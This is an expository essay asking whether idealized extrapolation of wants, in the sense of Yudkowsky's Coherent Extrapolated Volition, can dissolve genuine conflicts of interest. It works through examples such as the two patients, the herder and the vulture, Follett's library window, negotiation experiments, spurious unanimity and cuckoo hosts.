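# Whether Idealized Extrapolation Can Dissolve Genuine Conflicts of Interest

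## What extrapolation is and what a conflict of interest is

Extrapolated volition is what a being would want if it knew more, reasoned better and had grown in ways it would itself endorse. The idea starts from the fact that people's requests often rest on mistakes, and granting a mistaken request may do the person no good. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), applied the idea to artificial intelligence. He proposed that a machine far more capable than any human should act on the wishes human beings would share if they were wiser and better informed.

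Sharing is difficult because people want incompatible things. So do animals, in a looser sense, since a lion eats by killing gazelles. Some of these conflicts may come from ignorance, in which case idealizing the parties could end them, but others may survive any amount of learning and reflection. To tell them apart, we need to define fairly exactly what the idealizing process does and what a conflict is.

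### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky explains volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two closed boxes, A and B. Fred guesses that it is in A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A has done what Fred asked but has not helped him.

Fred chooses box A because he wants the diamond and doesn't know it is in box B. He will predictably regret his decision when he opens the box. His volition is for B, though, because he would have picked B had he known where the diamond was. A being's volition is what it would want under stated better conditions, rather than what it now chooses.

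Someone has to state the conditions for extrapolation because, as Yudkowsky remarks, a person's volition cannot be observed directly. To extrapolate Fred's volition, a helper starts with Fred's present mind, adds what the helper knows, and works out what Fred would then want. Calling a procedure extrapolation does not guarantee that it does this. For example, Yudkowsky imagines a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads an answer from the waving of its leaves. That answer is not Fred's volition, because nothing in it came from Fred.

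The diamond case looks easy because the Fred who knows where the diamond is hardly differs from the Fred who doesn't. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks how this Fred would want someone to program a safe AI. To answer, Fred would need years of education, new skills, and views on moral questions he cannot yet phrase. Different educations might lead him to different answers. Even so, some of his present wishes apply directly. He would not want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he does not know what a paperclip is.

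### The four phrases

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on the wishes that humanity's extrapolated volitions have in common. He defines it, in what he calls poetic terms, as what we would wish for under four conditions: we would have more knowledge, think more quickly, be closer to the people we want to be, and have matured further in each other's company. His definition has a short phrase for each condition.

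The phrase *knew more* covers the diamond case. Fred's beliefs change and his want, the diamond, stays where it was.

*Thought faster* means giving the person more reasoning but no new facts. Yudkowsky stretches the phrase to include thinking better. His example is a person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week of thought would see and prefer a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. Here too, extrapolation changes the person's method but not their goal.

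The phrase *were more the people we wished we were* allows extrapolation to change the desires themselves. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and this conviction would deepen as he matured. If he had less hatred, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. This argument depends on Fred already holding a standard that condemns his own desire. The phrase would give much less reason to set aside the desire of a man who hated Steve and was content to hate him.

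The phrase *had grown up farther together* adds other people to the extrapolation. People form their views in company, so a procedure that matured each person alone, in what Yudkowsky calls a padded cell, would predict someone who was never going to exist. He also wants the extrapolation to capture the social forces that make people nicer. He hopes these would win out over the forces that make people worse, and allows that the procedure might not extrapolate some influences at all. He concedes that social interaction is probably intractable to predict in the real world, but thinks it is no more so than a single person's volition.

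Under two further clauses, the procedure counts only those desires that people want it to count, and it can rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists different conditions: we would know everything the AI knew, think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and know ourselves perfectly and have better self-control. The list leaves out growing up together. That is a loss for conflicts between people, because growing up together was the only condition that involved the parties living with each other.

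### Spread, muddle, distance and coherence

Yudkowsky uses three measures for how well an extrapolation has gone, and admits that they are makeshift.

*Spread* is unpredictability in the result. For example, there may be a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and no procedure can predict it better than that. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated volition to the being's present self. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation, as with the diamond. At medium distance, where Yudkowsky places the case of Steve, someone would need long education and argument before the point became obvious. At long distance, they would find the result incomprehensible.

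The phrases affect these measures in ways that are hard to predict. Someone unsure what kind of person to become carries that doubt into thousands of later choices, which widens the spread. A wish for self-improvement can also narrow it, as in Yudkowsky's example of a person who is undecided between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

The distance of an extrapolation also limits what a helper may do. Yudkowsky thinks a human friend should stop extrapolating where the other person would no longer readily agree, because people do it badly and tend to meddle in others' lives "for their own good". He lets a machine go further, but thinks a remote future self should have strong power to warn us off something we would regret and only weak power to make us do something we cannot understand.

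*Coherence* is strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions without strong opposition. It depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak, muddled preference in 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one in 10%. Yudkowsky wants coherence to be easier to block than to create. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might agree after extrapolation that they do not want to become paperclips, but still disagree about the best pizza topping. The procedure does not force agreement, and Yudkowsky says it might find that there is nothing humanity wants in this sense.

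The *extrapolation base* is the set of beings whose volitions the procedure extrapolates and combines. In CEV, it consists only of living humans. Yudkowsky starts with the billions of humans "as they exist today" and leaves it to their extrapolated volitions whether to admit chimpanzees later. CEV therefore takes lions and gazelles into account only through what humans would want for them. Applying the four phrases to a lion extends the idea beyond the proposal.

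Yudkowsky also said that parts of the essay were out of date within two days of publication. He withdrew the rules about how much coherence should justify how much action. He came to think that such rules belonged, if anywhere, in a later arrangement that people might choose, because building them in from the start would make it too hard to replace a flawed first procedure. He added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. He did not withdraw the four phrases, and they remain a usable description of what idealizing a mind involves, whether or not the machine is ever built.

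### Conflicts of interest, zero-sum outcomes and the feasible set

In this report, a conflict of interest is a situation in which no available outcome gives every party what it most wants. CORE Econ's *Glossary*, part of an economics textbook, gives nearly the same definition in terms of gains: for one party to gain more, another must do less well. This differs from the usual newspaper sense, in which an official has a private stake in a public decision.

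Suppose two patients, Ana and Ben, have the same fatal illness and one dose of medicine between them. Each wants to recover above all else. The numbers are chances of recovery.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ana gets the dose | 1 | 0 |
| Ben gets the dose | 0 | 1 |

A set of outcomes is *zero-sum* when whatever one party gains another loses. Moving from the upper row to the lower gives Ben exactly what it takes from Ana. Each row here adds up to one, so the table is strictly "constant-sum", but subtracting a half from every entry brings each total to zero without changing anything of substance. EBSCO's *Zero Sum Game* traces the concept to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on the choices of others. A Macmillan textbook calls such games "total conflict" games.

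Most conflicts of interest are milder. Suppose the dose can be split, and half a dose gives a 0.7 chance of recovery. The table gains a third row, 0.7 and 0.7, which adds up to 1.4. The outcomes are no longer zero-sum, because the total is higher when the patients share than when either gets the whole dose. Ana and Ben still have a conflict of interest, since each would do better with the whole dose.

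The rows of the table make up the *feasible set*, which is the set of outcomes that someone can bring about with the means at hand, including technology. If the pharmacist finds a second dose in the cupboard, the set gains a row with 1 for Ana and 1 for Ben, and the conflict ends even though neither patient has learned anything or become a better person.

The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung built a general theory around this point in *Theories of conflict*, written mostly in the early 1970s. He defines a conflict as a case in which no achievable combination of results is acceptable to all the parties. A conflict can therefore end through a change in what the parties accept or in what is achievable. Galtung argues that known reality is only a fraction of what people could bring about, so goals that are incompatible today may be compatible in the future. He also makes clear that the end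 of a conflict need not be good or just, since killing one of the parties would end it too.

### Quarrels and moral disagreements

A conflict of interest can exist without a quarrel, and a quarrel without a conflict of interest. Ana and Ben might be devoted friends, or lie in separate wards without knowing of each other, and the table would be the same. Two people can also shout at each other with nothing at stake. Galtung therefore treats the incompatibility of goals separately from hostile attitudes and hostile behaviour. *Conflict, interest and strategy* criticizes Robert Axelrod's 1970 measure of conflict for capturing how far interests conflict but not how likely the parties are to fight.

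A conflict of interest also differs from a moral disagreement. In *Competition and dissensus*, Aubert (1963) calls the first competition and the second dissensus. Ana and Ben are competing for the medicine. Two doctors who disagree about whether the younger or the sicker patient should get it first are in dissensus, and neither stands to gain any of it. In practice the two types often mix. *Conflict of interest and value dissensus* defines a conflict of interest as a difference in preferences over how to distribute a scarce resource, and proposes that the conflict intensifies when the parties explicitly derive their positions from a disagreement about values. But the two types need different remedies. Better arguments might bring the doctors to agree, whereas Ana and Ben could agree on every ethical question and still compete for the medicine, because each wants to live.

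Some definitions do not clearly separate conflicts of interest from disagreements. Another edition of the CORE Econ glossary defines a conflict of interest in terms of disagreement over how a decision should turn out or how goods should be allocated. This definition works for people but not for a lion and a gazelle, which have no opinions about allocations and so cannot disagree about one.

### A lion, a gazelle and a fly

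Three animals represent the hardest cases: a lion, a gazelle that the lion hunts, and a fly. The table for the two patients also fits the lion and the gazelle, with the gazelle's body replacing the dose. The fly differs because its larvae eat the flesh of an animal that is still alive.

A being's *interest* is what is good for it, and its *volition* is what it would want under better conditions. The gazelle clearly has an interest in not being eaten, but whether it has a volition is debatable. The condition *knew more* seems to fit it well enough, since a gazelle that knew where the lion lay would run the other way, much as Fred would switch boxes. *Were more the people we wished we were* fits badly because it requires wishes about one's own character, which is a lot to ascribe to a gazelle and even more to a fly. If we first gave the gazelle a capacity for moral reflection and then asked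 what it wanted, we might be studying a new creature we had made, and the procedure would be open to the complaint about the potted plant.

The gap between volition and interests also exists in humans. Yudkowsky observes that an infant's mind at six months contains no plan to become an adult, so an extrapolation from that mind alone might not want what adults would call rescue. People still attribute interests to infants. Galtung also allows for interests that their holders have never formed into goals, although he uses "conflict of interest" more narrowly than this report does, only for exploitation and similar lopsided relations. Where it is doubtful that an animal has a volition, the conflict to examine is between interests, meaning that no available outcome is good for both parties.

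All four phrases describe changes to the parties: corrected beliefs, better reasoning, or altered wants. None of these changes adds a second dose to the cupboard, though a party who thought better might notice one that everyone had overlooked. Yudkowsky's list of what disagreements may rest on is similar: different guesses about facts, poor solutions to problems, impulses that would matter less in the people we wished we were, and decisions we would not want our volitions to include. The list does not cover two parties who believe only what is true, want only what they would still want on reflection, and need the same body. So the question is which of the four phrases could remove which kind of conflict: one that rests on a false belief, on bad reasoning, or on a want its owner would disown or outgrow alongside others, or one in which no feasible outcome is good for everyone.

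## How correcting false beliefs removes a conflict

Knowing more can end a conflict when one party wants what it is fighting for only because of a false belief. In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), the American philosopher Charles Stevenson asked how far knowledge can resolve conflicts. His subject was moral argument, but one of his main examples is two people deciding how to spend an evening. One wants to go to the cinema and the other to the symphony, and each keeps trying to change the other's mind.

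These two may agree on every fact. Stevenson therefore separates two kinds of disagreement. In a disagreement in belief, which is common in science, one person believes something and the other disbelieves it. In the other kind, one person favours something the other opposes, and neither is content to leave the other's view unchanged. Stevenson called this "disagreement in interest" in 1937 and "disagreement in attitude" in his 1944 book *Ethics and Language*. The later name is less confusing here, because this report uses "interest" to mean what is good for a being.

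Facts can settle a disagreement in attitude. In Stevenson's example, one person wants to see a film and the other wants to go to a concert. The first mentions that the film stars Greta Garbo, hoping that the second, who admires her, will now want to see it. The second replies that Toscanini is conducting an all-Beethoven programme. Either piece of news might change the listener's preference, because what people want depends partly on what they believe about it. Stevenson concludes that people who disagree in attitude would often come to agree if they knew exactly what the disputed thing was and what would follow from it.

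Stevenson then supposes that both sides apply the methods of science exhaustively, consistently and without error, and asks whether they would always end up agreeing. This is close to Yudkowsky's condition *knew more*, taken to its limit. Stevenson answers that they would agree only sometimes. Two people who know every consequence of a public dole might still disagree about it because one is sympathetic and the other is cold, or because one is poor and unemployed and the other is rich. More facts are unlikely to resolve the second disagreement, since both people may understand perfectly well which of them the dole would benefit.

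Stevenson thinks no rational method can produce agreement in such cases, though persuasion might. The sympathetic person could describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the cold person comes to care about them. Stevenson sees nothing shameful in this, and thinks our personalities grow only through such contact with others. But this kind of persuasion changes what the cold person wants without necessarily correcting any belief. An extrapolation that reached agreement this way would rely on Yudkowsky's conditions about character and growing up together, and would need to justify the change on those grounds.

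Stevenson's point about belief also applies to a conflict of interest in which nobody is trying to change anyone's mind, such as Ana and Ben's conflict over the single dose of medicine. If Ben learned that his doctor had misdiagnosed him and that he was healthy, he would have no use for the medicine, and the conflict would end.

### The herder, the vulture and the wolf

Suppose a herder cares only about money and has a calf worth 100. A vulture has settled nearby, and he believes there is a 0.5 chance that it will kill the calf. Shooting the vulture would remove the danger and cost him 5.

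His expected loss from leaving the vulture alone is the chance of losing the calf times its value, or 0.5 × 100 = 50. He expects to gain 45 by spending 5 to avoid this loss, so he wants the vulture dead. In fact, the chance is only 0.01, so the expected loss is 1, and spending 5 to avoid it leaves him 4 worse off.

The table adds a wolf that does kill calves. The herder overestimates this danger too, but only slightly.

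| Animal and chance of losing the calf | Expected loss avoided | Cost of shooting | Gain from shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulture, as the herder believes: 0.5 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Vulture, in fact: 0.01 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Wolf, as the herder believes: 0.5 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Wolf, in fact: 0.4 | 40 | 5 | 35 |

Once the herder knows the truth about the vulture, he puts his gun away for his own sake, which is also good for the vulture. This doesn't require him to become kinder or the vulture to learn anything. Sparing the vulture was always better for him, so its interest conflicted only with his mistaken plan, not with his own interest. This is a belief-based conflict, meaning one that would disappear if the parties' factual errors were corrected.

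In the wolf example, the herder's expected gain from shooting falls from 45 to 35 when he learns the truth. He still wants to shoot, so the remaining conflict does not come from his mistake. Better information can also create a conflict, since a herder who wrongly thought wolves harmless would have left them alone until he learned otherwise.

The herder will spare the vulture if he believes the chance of losing the calf is below 0.05, even if he doesn't know the exact risk. At 0.05, the expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5, which equals the cost of shooting. A partial correction may therefore not change his decision. If someone talked him down from 0.5 to 0.2, he would be much closer to the truth but would still expect to gain 15 by shooting.

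The result also depends on the price of shooting. The vulture poses a small risk, which costs the herder 1 on average. If he could shoot it for 0.50, he would gain 0.50, so he would want to shoot even if all his beliefs were true. Correcting his belief ends the conflict only because the cheapest way to get rid of the bird costs more than the harm it does. A herder who hated vultures might also shoot despite knowing the true figures, if he would pay more than 4 for the pleasure of killing one. In Stevenson's terms, his attitude would no longer rest on belief alone.

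Suppose a neighbour wants the vulture to live and correctly puts the risk at 0.01. If the two average their estimates, they get about 0.25, which neither believes, and the herder would still shoot, expecting to gain about 20. In a similar example from Arbital, two scientists disagree about the mass of an electron by a factor of a million. Both would object to building an AI that assumed a figure in between, but both might accept one that worked out the answer from evidence. Similarly, the herder and his neighbour could agree to count dead calves for a season. Arbital remarks that such agreements are easier to reach while the answer is still unknown. The herder could accept the count more readily than the hater of vultures, because it bears on everything the herder cares about.

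### The library window

The herder was mistaken about what the vulture would do, but people also misjudge what others want and overlook outcomes that would suit everyone. The American management writer Mary Parker Follett gave a well-known example in her lecture *Constructive Conflict* (Follett, 1925). In a small room of the Harvard Library, another reader wanted the window open and she wanted it shut. They opened a window in the next room, where no one was sitting. This suited them both because she had only wanted to keep the north wind off herself, and the other reader had only wanted more air.

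In the table, 1 means that the reader gets what he or she was really after.

| Outcome | Follett | Other reader |
|---|---|---|
| This window open | 0 | 1 |
| This window shut | 1 | 0 |
| Window open in the next room | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows have the same pattern as the table for Ana and Ben. The third row was also feasible from the start, because the next room was empty and had a window. The readers only had to find out each other's reasons and think of the room. Neither had to give up a want, and Follett was right that the north wind would have blown on her. This solution would not have worked if someone who hated draughts had been sitting under every window in the next room.

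Follett calls this kind of solution *integration* and contrasts it with domination, where one side wins, and with compromise, where each side gives something up. Opening the window halfway would have been a compromise, leaving her with some draught and the other reader with less air. She thinks compromises tend not to last, because people who have given up part of what they wanted will try to get it later.

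Integration requires each side to know what the other really wants, and bargaining gives people reasons to hide it. Follett describes a wage dispute in Massachusetts in which the lowest-paid women earned $8 or $9 a week and two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Nobody could seriously expect such a rise, so the employers learned nothing about what the women thought they should be paid. Her first rule is therefore to bring the real issue into the open. She claims only that people could "often" integrate where they now compromise, and she doesn't deny that life contains tragedy.

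The window story later became a standard one in the teaching of negotiation. Kluwer Mediation Blog's *To Mary Parker Follett an apology from a fan* (2021) traces it to the acknowledgements of *Getting to Yes*, a 1981 handbook that credits Follett with the story of "two men quarrelling in a library". The story illustrates well how a conflict can disappear, but we cannot infer from one anecdote how many conflicts are like it.

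In *Resolution of Conflict* (1973), the social psychologist Morton Deutsch called a conflict *false* if it has no objective basis and comes from misperception. The herder's conflict with the vulture is of this kind. The readers' conflict over the window is closer to what Deutsch called a *contingent* conflict, which ADR Times' *Morton's Resolution Model* describes as one that a factor outside the dispute can affect. Here that factor was the empty room. The conflict with the wolf is what Deutsch called *veridical*, meaning that one side's win is the other's loss. Knowledge alone is enough to end a false conflict. It can also end a contingent one if a way out exists and the parties only need to notice it.

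### How often people miss compatible interests

Psychologists have tested how well people recognize that they want the same thing. They have two people simulate a negotiation over several issues, such as the price, delivery date and financing of a sale. The psychologists decide how much each outcome is worth to each side, so they know where both sides want the same thing and can check whether the negotiators find out.

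Participants in such experiments tend to make two mistakes. One is the *fixed-sum error*, the belief that whatever one side gains, the other must lose. Suppose a buyer and a seller are negotiating the price and the delivery date. Getting her way on delivery is worth 30 to the buyer, and getting her way on price is worth 10. For the seller, price is worth 30 and delivery 10. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 20. If the buyer gives way on price and the seller on delivery, each gets 30.

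The *incompatibility error* is the belief that the other side wants the opposite on some issue when it wants the same thing. Bazerman (2003), in *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, gives the example of a company that wants to train its employees more so that they can do more flexible work. The employees also want more training, because it would make their jobs more secure. But each side assumes the other is against it, so they settle for less training than either wanted.

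Correcting these errors affects conflicts differently. When the company and its employees learn the truth, they have nothing left to dispute about training. Correcting the fixed-sum error lets the buyer and the seller both do better, but their conflict remains because each would still prefer to win on both issues and get 40.

In a simulation by the psychologist Leigh Thompson that Bazerman describes, pairs negotiated eight issues, including two on which both sides wanted the same outcome. Even so, 39% of the pairs failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of the two. Negotiators who did agree on it often believed, wrongly, that they had beaten the other side on the issue.

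Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, ran two studies of what people believe about each other's interests and how those beliefs affect the result. Most participants began by expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Those who corrected this belief mostly did so within the first few minutes, and people who corrected it early earned more than people who corrected it late. A substantial number never noticed the interests they shared with the other side. This error appeared to be unrelated to the belief that interests were completely opposed, so correcting one may not correct the other.

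Thompson and Hastie, in *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, found the fixed-sum assumption in people's rating-scale answers, their numerical estimates, and what they said when thinking aloud. Many participants became less biased as they negotiated. Those who continued to miss or underestimate the chance of joint gain did worse.

The mistake may persist partly because people take an opponent's consent as a sign that a deal is bad for them. Bazerman quotes Floyd Spence, a US congressman, who reasoned that the Russians would never accept an arms treaty against their interests, and that a treaty in their interests could not be in America's. By this reasoning, America should reject any treaty the Russians would accept.

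In a 1990 study that Bazerman also reports, Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked people to judge an arms reduction proposal. They truthfully told one group that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had made it, and led another to believe that President Reagan had.

| Whom the proposal favoured | Told it was Gorbachev's | Told it was Reagan's |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union | 56% | 27% |
| Both sides equally | 28% | 45% |
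| The United States | 16% | 27% |

Some of this difference may be sensible, because when a rival proposes something, that is evidence that it suits them. But a proposal can suit a rival without harming you, and people who assume otherwise will reject outcomes that are good for everyone.

### Who notices, and whether noticing is enough

An AI that extrapolated both parties' volitions would judge their interests from the outside. Some evidence suggests that outsiders have an advantage in this. In the first of three experiments in *They saw a negotiation*, neutral observers detected compatible interests more often than the negotiators did. In the second, high involvement made partisan observers less accurate and neutral observers more accurate. The third gave similar results. A neutral party that pays close attention therefore seems well placed to recognize a needless conflict.

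Negotiating in teams also helps. Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996) found in *Team negotiation* that when at least one side was a team, the negotiators exchanged more information, judged each other's interests more accurately and made a larger joint profit. But teams of friends judged less accurately than teams of non-friends, and reached fewer integrative agreements. This is a reason to doubt that Yudkowsky's condition *had grown up farther together* would clear up misunderstandings by itself. However, the friends in the study were teammates, and friendship between the two sides might have a different effect.

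Negotiators have to draw out each other's priorities. Bazerman suggests making three different offers at once that are equally good for your own side. If the other party rejects all three but dislikes two more than the third, you have learned something about its priorities. He also recommends sharing information directly, but notes that people fail to do so even within a single company, and that the other side may misuse what it learns. A system that could work out what both sides wanted would not depend on their willingness to reveal it, though it might still have to convince them that it was right.

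Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, combined 32 experiments on what they call the lose-lose effect, in which two people settle on an outcome that is worse for both than another one readily available. They conclude that such agreements are pervasive and usually trace them to false beliefs about the other person's interests. But people sometimes accept the worse outcome even when they realize that their interests are compatible. These people already have the relevant information about the other side, so extrapolation could help them only by improving their reasoning or changing something else about them.

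These experiments do not measure how many real conflicts rest on error, because the experimenters built in the shared interests and then counted how often people missed them. The 39% figure therefore describes what happens when compatible issues exist. It is not an estimate of how often they exist between employers and workers or between countries, let alone between herders and wolves. Bazerman thinks that only a small percentage of negotiations are purely about dividing a fixed amount, but he is writing about business, where the parties usually have many issues to trade. He accepts that the amount really is fixed in some cases, such as athletic competitions and admission to academic programmes. An athlete who learned everything about her rivals would still want the same gold medal as they do.

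### Deliberation about public questions

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) had people in Britain write down their opinions on social and political questions in small groups. A language model drafted statements meant to win the whole group's support, the participants criticized a draft, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those written by human mediators, and their views often moved closer together during the exercise.

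This result gives some hope that discussion brings people together, but the experiment only partly tests the effect of knowledge. The model worked from the participants' opinions and criticisms without checking their facts. A person who changed their mind might have learned something true, or might have found a well-written statement persuasive, as a speech might move the cold man in Stevenson's example. The experiment does not cleanly separate these explanations. People can also endorse the same statement while wanting different things, especially if it is worded generally.

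Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, looked for the values behind people's opinions, much as Follett looked for the reason behind the demand for an open window. A chatbot asked Americans how an AI should respond to someone in a difficult situation, such as a person seeking advice about abortion, and helped them describe the value behind their answer. Other participants judged whether one value was wiser than another in that situation. The researchers combined these judgments into a *moral graph*, in which a link from one value to another means that people consider the second wiser. Most participants thought the result was fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest.

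The moral graph comes closer to extrapolation than an opinion poll does, because it records which changes of view people regard as improvements. But people can accept a procedure as fair without wanting what it recommends. The participants were also advising a chatbot on how to treat someone else, so those whose values lost did not have to give up anything they needed.

In Aubert's terms, both studies deal mainly with dissensus, or disagreement about what is true or right, and hardly at all with competition for a scarce good. Some of the political questions may have affected participants' taxes or public services, but no group had to decide, as Ana and Ben do, which of its members would get something the others also needed.

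## How better information can create a conflict

Two farmers share a stream. A planned canal would carry all the water to one of their farms, and the builders will dig only if both farmers agree. The farmer who gets the water will gain 10 and the other will lose 10. Each is 90% sure that the canal will come to his own land.

Each farmer therefore expects to gain (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 10) = 8, and both say yes. In fact, the canal will go to the first farmer. Once they both know this, the second farmer says no.

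| Outcome | First farmer | Second farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Canal, as each farmer believes | 8 | 8 |
| Canal, in fact | 10 | −10 |
| No canal | 0 | 0 |

When the herder learned the truth about the vulture, a conflict ended. Here, the truth ends an agreement.

The farmers could not both have been right, since their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1. Both wanted the canal only because they disagreed about where the water would go. Suppose they had agreed that the water would go to the first farmer with probability *p*. The first farmer would expect to gain 20*p* − 10 and the second would expect to gain 10 − 20*p*. If one of these numbers is positive, the other is negative, so no shared estimate could have made both farmers want the canal.

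Neither farmer has a reason to order a survey of the route. Each thinks a survey would almost certainly prove him right, but that his neighbour would then withdraw and there would be no canal, so their mistake could easily last until the water arrives.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Under the Pareto principle in economics, if everyone in a society prefers one option to another, whoever decides for that society should prefer it too. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) objected that the principle ignores people's reasons. He used the term *spurious unanimity* for cases where people prefer the same thing for conflicting reasons.

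Mongin's example is a poor country with old traditions that could build a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. One group thinks the bridge will bring in enough goods and people to end the old way of life, and wants that to happen. The other group treasures the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. An international organization will pay for the bridge if the people agree, and they do. Mongin argues that this unanimity gives the organization no reason to build it, because the decision should depend on people's reasons, and here those reasons conflict.

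Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. A man who puts his chance of winning at *p* values fighting at *p* − 5(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* is more than five-sixths, or about 83%. Both men want to fight because each is at least 85% sure he will win. They agree to the duel only because they disagree about both which outcome is better and which is more likely. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that society cannot use the men's agreement to justify the duel, but not that the duel should be prevented.

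They propose that society should defer to unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities. They prove that such a society must combine its members' beliefs and wants separately, each as a weighted sum. With equal weights, the farmers' estimates of 0.9 and 0.1 that the first farmer will get the water average to 0.5. Their gains and losses then cancel, so the canal is worth 0. Averaging keeps the farmers' agreement from misleading society but, as with the herder and his neighbour, does not show what is true.

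People can also agree on something false without being overconfident. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private, and put it back. Each is then asked whether the number of white balls drawn was odd or even. Both drew white. Each reasons that the other probably drew black, and so is 90% sure that the number is odd. But an observer who hears both answers can infer that both drew white, which makes the number even. Both people reasoned correctly from what they had seen, and they would correct themselves if they heard each other's answers. *Knew more* therefore has to include what the other parties know. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that even the restricted rule from Gilboa and colleagues can endorse a unanimous preference that everyone would drop after pooling their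 private information.

Some agreements that people reach for opposite reasons would survive full knowledge. In another version of Mongin's bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. The "cynics" want the old way of life destroyed but dislike the added convenience for the poor, because poor people who are better off may demand more say in politics. The "sentimentalists" want poor people's lives to be more convenient but dislike losing the old way of life. Both groups support the bridge if each cares more about the result it likes than the one it dislikes.

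Mongin thinks this unanimity is spurious too. That is harder to accept, because nobody is mistaken and both groups prefer what they will get to having no bridge. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) object to trades that rest on incompatible beliefs, since someone may be wrong. They note that people commonly accept trades that rest on different tastes, because tastes cannot be wrong. No further fact would bring the cynics and sentimentalists into conflict, but a new option might. If someone found a way to bring the convenience without harming the traditions, the sentimentalists would welcome it and the cynics would oppose it.

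### The bird that feeds a cuckoo

A small bird feeding a cuckoo chick is in a similar position to the second farmer voting for the canal. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests, and its chick usually throws out all the host's own young, as *Relationships between egg-recognition and egg-ejection in a grasp-ejector species* describes. The host feeds the chick anyway. An observer would see no sign of conflict, but a host that recognized the chick might stop feeding it.

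Some hosts learn to recognize foreign eggs. *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* reports that inexperienced hosts accept such eggs, while older ones get better at recognizing them. In *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed single eggs in the nests of grey bushchats, a common cuckoo host in Yunnan, China. The bushchats rejected 93.3% of the white eggs of the white-rumped munia but only 5.56% of blue model eggs. They also adjusted their behaviour after encountering a foreign egg.

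Better recognition by hosts can in turn lead to better disguises. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* confirms by experiment that American robins, in whose nests brown-headed cowbirds lay eggs, treat foreign eggs differently after earlier experience with them. In the paper's model of many generations, the more hosts learn, the less difference from their own eggs they tolerate, and the more closely the parasites' eggs come to resemble the hosts' eggs.

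Hosts are much worse at recognizing chicks than eggs. In *Ejecting chick cheats*, Grim (2011) notes that species which sometimes reject even close copies of their eggs typically accept chicks that look nothing like their own. He also discusses an exception among gerygones, Australian songbirds that remove living cuckoo chicks from their nests.

*Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* examines how the fan-tailed gerygone tells cuckoo chicks from its own. The bird lays two eggs on average, and the shining bronze-cuckoo usually removes one before laying her own, which leaves one egg of each kind. The parents therefore cannot pick the odd one out. They sometimes eject the cuckoo before their own chick has hatched, which suggests that they compare it with a mental template of their own chick.

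A bird can match a chick against a template without any idea who the chick's parents are. These studies therefore show that some hosts behave differently when they can tell the young apart, but not what a bird would want if it understood what a cuckoo was. A bird that wants only to feed whatever chick is begging in its nest could learn everything about cuckoos and carry on as before, but if it wants to feed its own young, the same knowledge would bring it into conflict with the cuckoo.

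### Whether the conflict was already there

In *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation*, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge argues that we should judge public deliberation both by how well it helps a group find a common good and by how well it reveals and clarifies conflicts. People can then negotiate or vote on what remains in dispute. She opposes a tradition, which includes the early work of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that sees deliberation as reasoning about the common good and treats competing interests as an intrusion. If nobody may mention self-interest, even a partly fair settlement becomes almost impossible, and decisions that people make without understanding their interests are less likely to last.

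In *The Place of Self-Interest and the Role of Power in Deliberative Democracy*, Mansbridge, Bohman and colleagues (2010) allow self-interest into deliberation as long as fairness constrains it. They treat the absence of coercion as an ideal to aim for, even though nobody can fully achieve it. They count fully cooperative negotiation as a form of deliberation, and argue that deliberation can complement methods such as voting.

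The farmers would benefit from comparing their reasons in this way before the digging started, because the second farmer could then refuse or ask for compensation. The outcomes are zero-sum, so no payment would leave both better off, but the second farmer would at least keep his share of the stream.

Mansbridge defines interests as what people would prefer if they had access to all information, including information about one another. This is close to Yudkowsky's condition *knew more*. By this definition, the farmers' interests conflicted even while they agreed, and they only learned of the conflict from the survey. Someone defending extrapolation could likewise argue that whenever added knowledge seems to create a conflict, extrapolation has revealed one that already existed.

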